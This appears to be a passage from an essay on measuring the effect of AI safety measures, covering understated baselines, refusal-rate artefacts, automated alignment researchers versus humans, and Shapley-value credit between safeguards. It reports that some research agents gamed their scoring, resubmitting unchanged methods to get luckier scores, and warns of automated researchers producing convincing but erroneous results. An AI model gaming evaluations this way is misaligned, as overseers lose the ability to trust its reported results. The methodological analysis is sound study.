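The gain of 21.4 points may also be too large because the model's starting score was low for reasons unrelated to its ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that most had understated the untrained models' scores. A model can lose marks because it puts its answer in an unexpected format, runs out of space or is run with unsuitable settings. Training may then mainly teach it to cope with the test. In several of the papers, the trained model scored lower than other researchers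 had reported for the untrained one.

Shao and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen model's score on MATH-500 at about 49%, while other groups had measured about 64%. In the discussion of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a forum version of the critique, a reader objected that a better test set-up might raise every score by 15 points, including those of the trained models. Chandak and colleagues replied that they could not retest the trained models because, to their knowledge, the papers had not released them. The table shows what follows if the trained models' scores would also rise, and if they would not.

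| Assumption | Gain, random rewards | Gain, correct rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the untrained score was 15 points too low | 6.4 | 14.1 | 7.7 |
| All scores were 15 points too low | 21.4 | 29.1 | 7.7 |

The second assumption would put the model trained on correct answers at about 93%, which seems high. Training had probably already taught the model some of what a better set-up would provide, so the true values probably lie between the rows. The last column stays the same because it compares one trained copy with another, so the untrained score cancels out. This is another advantage of a sham, provided the researcher tests both copies in the same way.

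Other evidence supports the critics. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to *Spurious Rewards* by the same group, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's result by 19.4% over its default prompt, without any training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiments and attributes much of the gain to learning a prompt format, since the untrained model did about as well without that format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that small differences in the prompt can substantially change this model's starting score.

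A safety measure can raise a model's measured refusal rate without making the model refuse more often. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests, but the scoring software detects only two thirds of its refusals because they are worded unusually. Its measured refusal rate is 40%. If safety training only standardises the wording of its refusals, the measured rate rises by 20 points to 60%, while the actual rate stays the same.

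### The best of 150 attempts

Chen and colleagues used their AI agents to ask a different question about credit, namely whether automated researchers find better safety training than people do. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, saw the scores and tried again for up to 48 hours. The measure was

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

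A model that rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. If better testing would have given it a starting score of 60, it has closed only a quarter of the gap, so this metric also depends on testing the untrained model properly.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could keep improving theirs.

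The scoring made this handicap worse. It combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. An idea that closed 60% of the gap on one test, 50% on another and none on a third would score zero, even though its ordinary average is 37%. An agent could notice the lack of improvement on the third test and fix it. In three of the seven cases, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

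The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods are all equally good and chance typically moves a measured score by 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points above the true value. People submitted about four ideas for each problem, and the highest of four scores will be only about 3 points above the true value. The agents would therefore appear to win by about 5 points even if their methods were no better than people's.

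Some agents deliberately exploited this luck. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. But selection does not explain all of the improvement, because the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour on a test that the agents never saw. This supports the claim that the methods work, but it does not show that people given the same number of attempts would have done worse.

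A second experiment tested the human ideas more fairly. Agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others, with the same opportunities to test and improve their ideas in both. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so human ideas seemed to add little for agents that had already read the published literature, much of which people wrote.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Not all of the 65% is due to Sonnet 5, because the early version had already received some alignment training. The researchers rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness. This is a sensible precaution against the problem in the anti-scheming study, but it covers only the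 awareness they could measure.

All of this work concerned misbehaviour that existing tests can detect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research involves tasks that people can't judge reliably. On such tasks, automated researchers might produce convincing results that contain errors neither they nor their supervisors notice, and a developer could credit a safety measure with an effect it doesn't have.

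### Dividing the credit between two safeguards

Developers usually apply several safeguards at once, and even with perfect measurements, each safeguard may not have a single effect size. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time without safeguards, 4% with only safety training, 4% with only a filter on its answers, and 3% with both. The filter cuts the failure rate by 16 percentage points on its own but by only 1 point when added after the training, and the same is true of the training when added after the filter.

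If the two safeguards caught failures independently, each would let through a fifth of what reached it, and together they would leave 20% × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. The actual figure is 3%, so they mostly miss the same cases.

Adding up the separate effects gives 32 points, more than the 20 there were to remove. Adding up what each contributes on top of the other gives 2. One way to make the credit add up is to average over both orders:

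(16 + 1) ÷ 2 = 8.5 points each

The two shares sum to the true total of 17. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to divide a bonus between two safety teams, but it doesn't show what would happen if the developer removed a safeguard. A second pair of safeguards might work only when both are present, such as an alarm that detects dangerous requests and a rule that blocks whatever sets it off.

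| Pair | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Average credit each | Added failures if one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 20% | 4% | 3% | 8.5 points | 1 point |
| Each needs the other | 20% | 20% | 3% | 8.5 points | 17 points |

The credit is the same in both cases, but removing one safeguard does almost no harm in the first and is disastrous in the second. No decision in either case changes failures by 8.5 points.

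The average also depends on how the developer counts filters. If two filters are exact copies and either one alone removes 16 points, each gets credit for 8. If the developer installs four copies, each gets credit for 4, although the filter itself hasn't changed.

An overlapping safeguard may still be worth keeping as a backup. Suppose the filter always works, but the safety training has no effect on 10% of requests, perhaps because they are in a language it didn't cover. The filter removes 16 points on those requests and 1 point on the rest. Its average contribution is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5 points, whereas a test on only the covered languages would show 1 point.

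A developer with two safeguards can measure all four combinations and publish the results. Ten safeguards have 1,024 combinations, so most developers would have to remove one safeguard at a time instead. If the safeguards overlap heavily, this method will make each one seem almost worthless, even though removing all ten would bring back every failure they prevent.
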